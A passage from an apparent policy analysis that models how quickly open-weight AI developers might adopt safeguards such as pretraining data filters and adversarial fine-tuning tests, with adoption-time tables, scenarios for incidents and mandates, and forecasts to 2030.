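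The table gives the first release at which the average number of adopters reaches five, the first at which it reaches nine, and the first at which the chance that all ten have adopted passes 50%.

| Chance of adoption at each release | Half | Nine in ten | All ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 7 years | 22.5 years | 26.5 years |
| 10% | 3.5 years | 11 years | 13 years |
| 20% | 2 years | 5.5 years | 6.5 years |
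| 30% | 1 year | 3.5 years | 4 years |
| 50% | 6 months | 2 years | 2 years |
| 90% | 6 months | 6 months | 1 year |

Much of the total time goes on the last few developers. At 20%, the first five take two years and the other five take four and a half more. The figures beyond a few years aren't predictions, since the list of leading developers will change long before then.

An incident or a mandate can be added by changing *p* partway through. The next table starts each case at 10%.

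| What happens | Half | Nine in ten | All ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3.5 years | 11 years | 13 years |
| An incident after one year raises the chance to 50% permanently | 1.5 years | 3 years | 3 years |
| The same incident, but the chance returns to 10% a year later | 1.5 years | 5.5 years | 7.5 years |
| A mandate after two years raises the chance to 90% for all ten | 2.5 years | 2.5 years | 2.5 years |
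| The same mandate reaches only six of the ten | 2.5 years | 7 years | 9 years |

The sizes of these jumps are guesses, but the pattern they produce is more reliable. A burst of attention gets the nearly willing developers to adopt the safeguard, then leaves the reluctant ones about as slow as before. A mandate with gaps also leaves the developers it doesn't cover about as slow as before. Attention or a mandate would have to last, and reach nearly every developer, to make much difference to the final holdouts.

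Several of the assumptions are false. Developers copy one another, so adoption speeds up once a few have started. If *p* starts at 5% and rises by five percentage points with each developer that adopts, half of the ten developers adopt within about 3 years and all of them within about 5, instead of 7 and 26.5. But companies also drop safeguards, as several have dropped safety promises, and a developer that filters one model may not filter the next.

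The six-month interval also suits some safeguards better than others. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 two months after GLM-5.2, and Moonshot launched Kimi K3.1 Pro about three months after K3. A developer could add a test or a staged rollout to each of these releases. But both companies built the newer model on a base they had already pretrained, so neither had a new chance to filter its pretraining data. Moonshot's last two new bases, for K2 and K3, came a year apart. If that gap is typical, the times in the tables should be doubled for a pretraining filter.

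### Adoption compared with the capability lag

If a safeguard starts to spread only when a closed model first shows a dangerous ability, it has only 4 to 7 months to spread, the lag that AISI measured. That is about one release in the adoption model. To reach nine in ten developers in that time, *p* would have to be 90%. At the 4% to 12% that the record suggests, an average of about one developer or fewer would adopt the safeguard after one release.

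The timing is worse for a pretraining filter, because the open-weight model that will match the closed one may already be in training when the danger becomes clear. Developers would have to start filtering before anyone has seen a model with the ability they are worried about. That is easier to justify in biology, where people agreed long ago on many of the dangerous subjects, than for a risk nobody has yet described.

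The comparison is less bleak if only the three most capable developers matter at first. At a *p* of 50%, the chance that all three have adopted the safeguard rises from 12.5% at their first release to about 42% by their second. Customers or a government could also press three companies much harder than ten.

Older models add a delay that the calculation leaves out. Chae and colleagues found some of Meta's OPT models, which date from 2022, among the 500 most-downloaded models in January 2026. Weak old models like these are mostly harmless, but the last strong generation released without the safeguard would remain a problem for as long as it was good enough for dangerous tasks.

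### What could speed adoption up or slow it down

Better tools are the most likely way to speed up adoption. PyTorch, the software that many developers use to train models, supported fine-tuning and reinforcement learning for Muse Spark Open on the day Meta released it. This support helps people customise the model and would help anyone remove its refusals, but it also makes an adversarial fine-tuning test easier to run. Thinking Machines has announced grants for safety research on its fine-tuning service. AI agents that write and run code could do much of the remaining work, such as sorting documents for a filter or trying many kinds of tampering. If an engineer could run overnight a test that once needed a specialist team, cost would no longer be a good reason to skip it.

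Cheap tools won't do much to spread a safeguard that makes the model worse. A company whose coding model falls a few points behind a rival's may lose customers within weeks, because users can switch easily. This is a good reason to expect biology filters to spread further than hacking filters, which could weaken the coding skills that developers sell.

Rivalry between countries makes developers more sensitive to any disadvantage a safeguard brings. When Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced Muse Glimmer, he said that American labs had to comply with many restrictions on training data that foreign labs did not, and asked Washington to reduce them, The Indian Express reports. Zuckerberg wasn't discussing safety filters, but a filter that only American companies had to use would invite the same complaint, and a Chinese developer could object in the same way to a rule made in Beijing.

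Slower releases would have a mixed effect. Moonshot reportedly expects a year or more between major models if it loses access to foreign chips, which would halve its opportunities to adopt a new safeguard. But dangerous models would also arrive less often, giving defenders more time to prepare. The worst combination would be frequent upgrades to an old base model trained on unfiltered data.

These forecasts are judgements, not outputs of the model. There is about an even chance that half the main open-weight developers will include adversarial fine-tuning tests in their published reports by the end of 2028, because the simple version is cheap and companies in both the United States and China have endorsed it. It is more likely than not that a company will release a large open-weight model with a thorough biology filter by the same date, most plausibly one that has already worked on the problem.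 The chance that every leading developer filters biology by 2030 is probably below 10%, unless the American and Chinese governments both require it.
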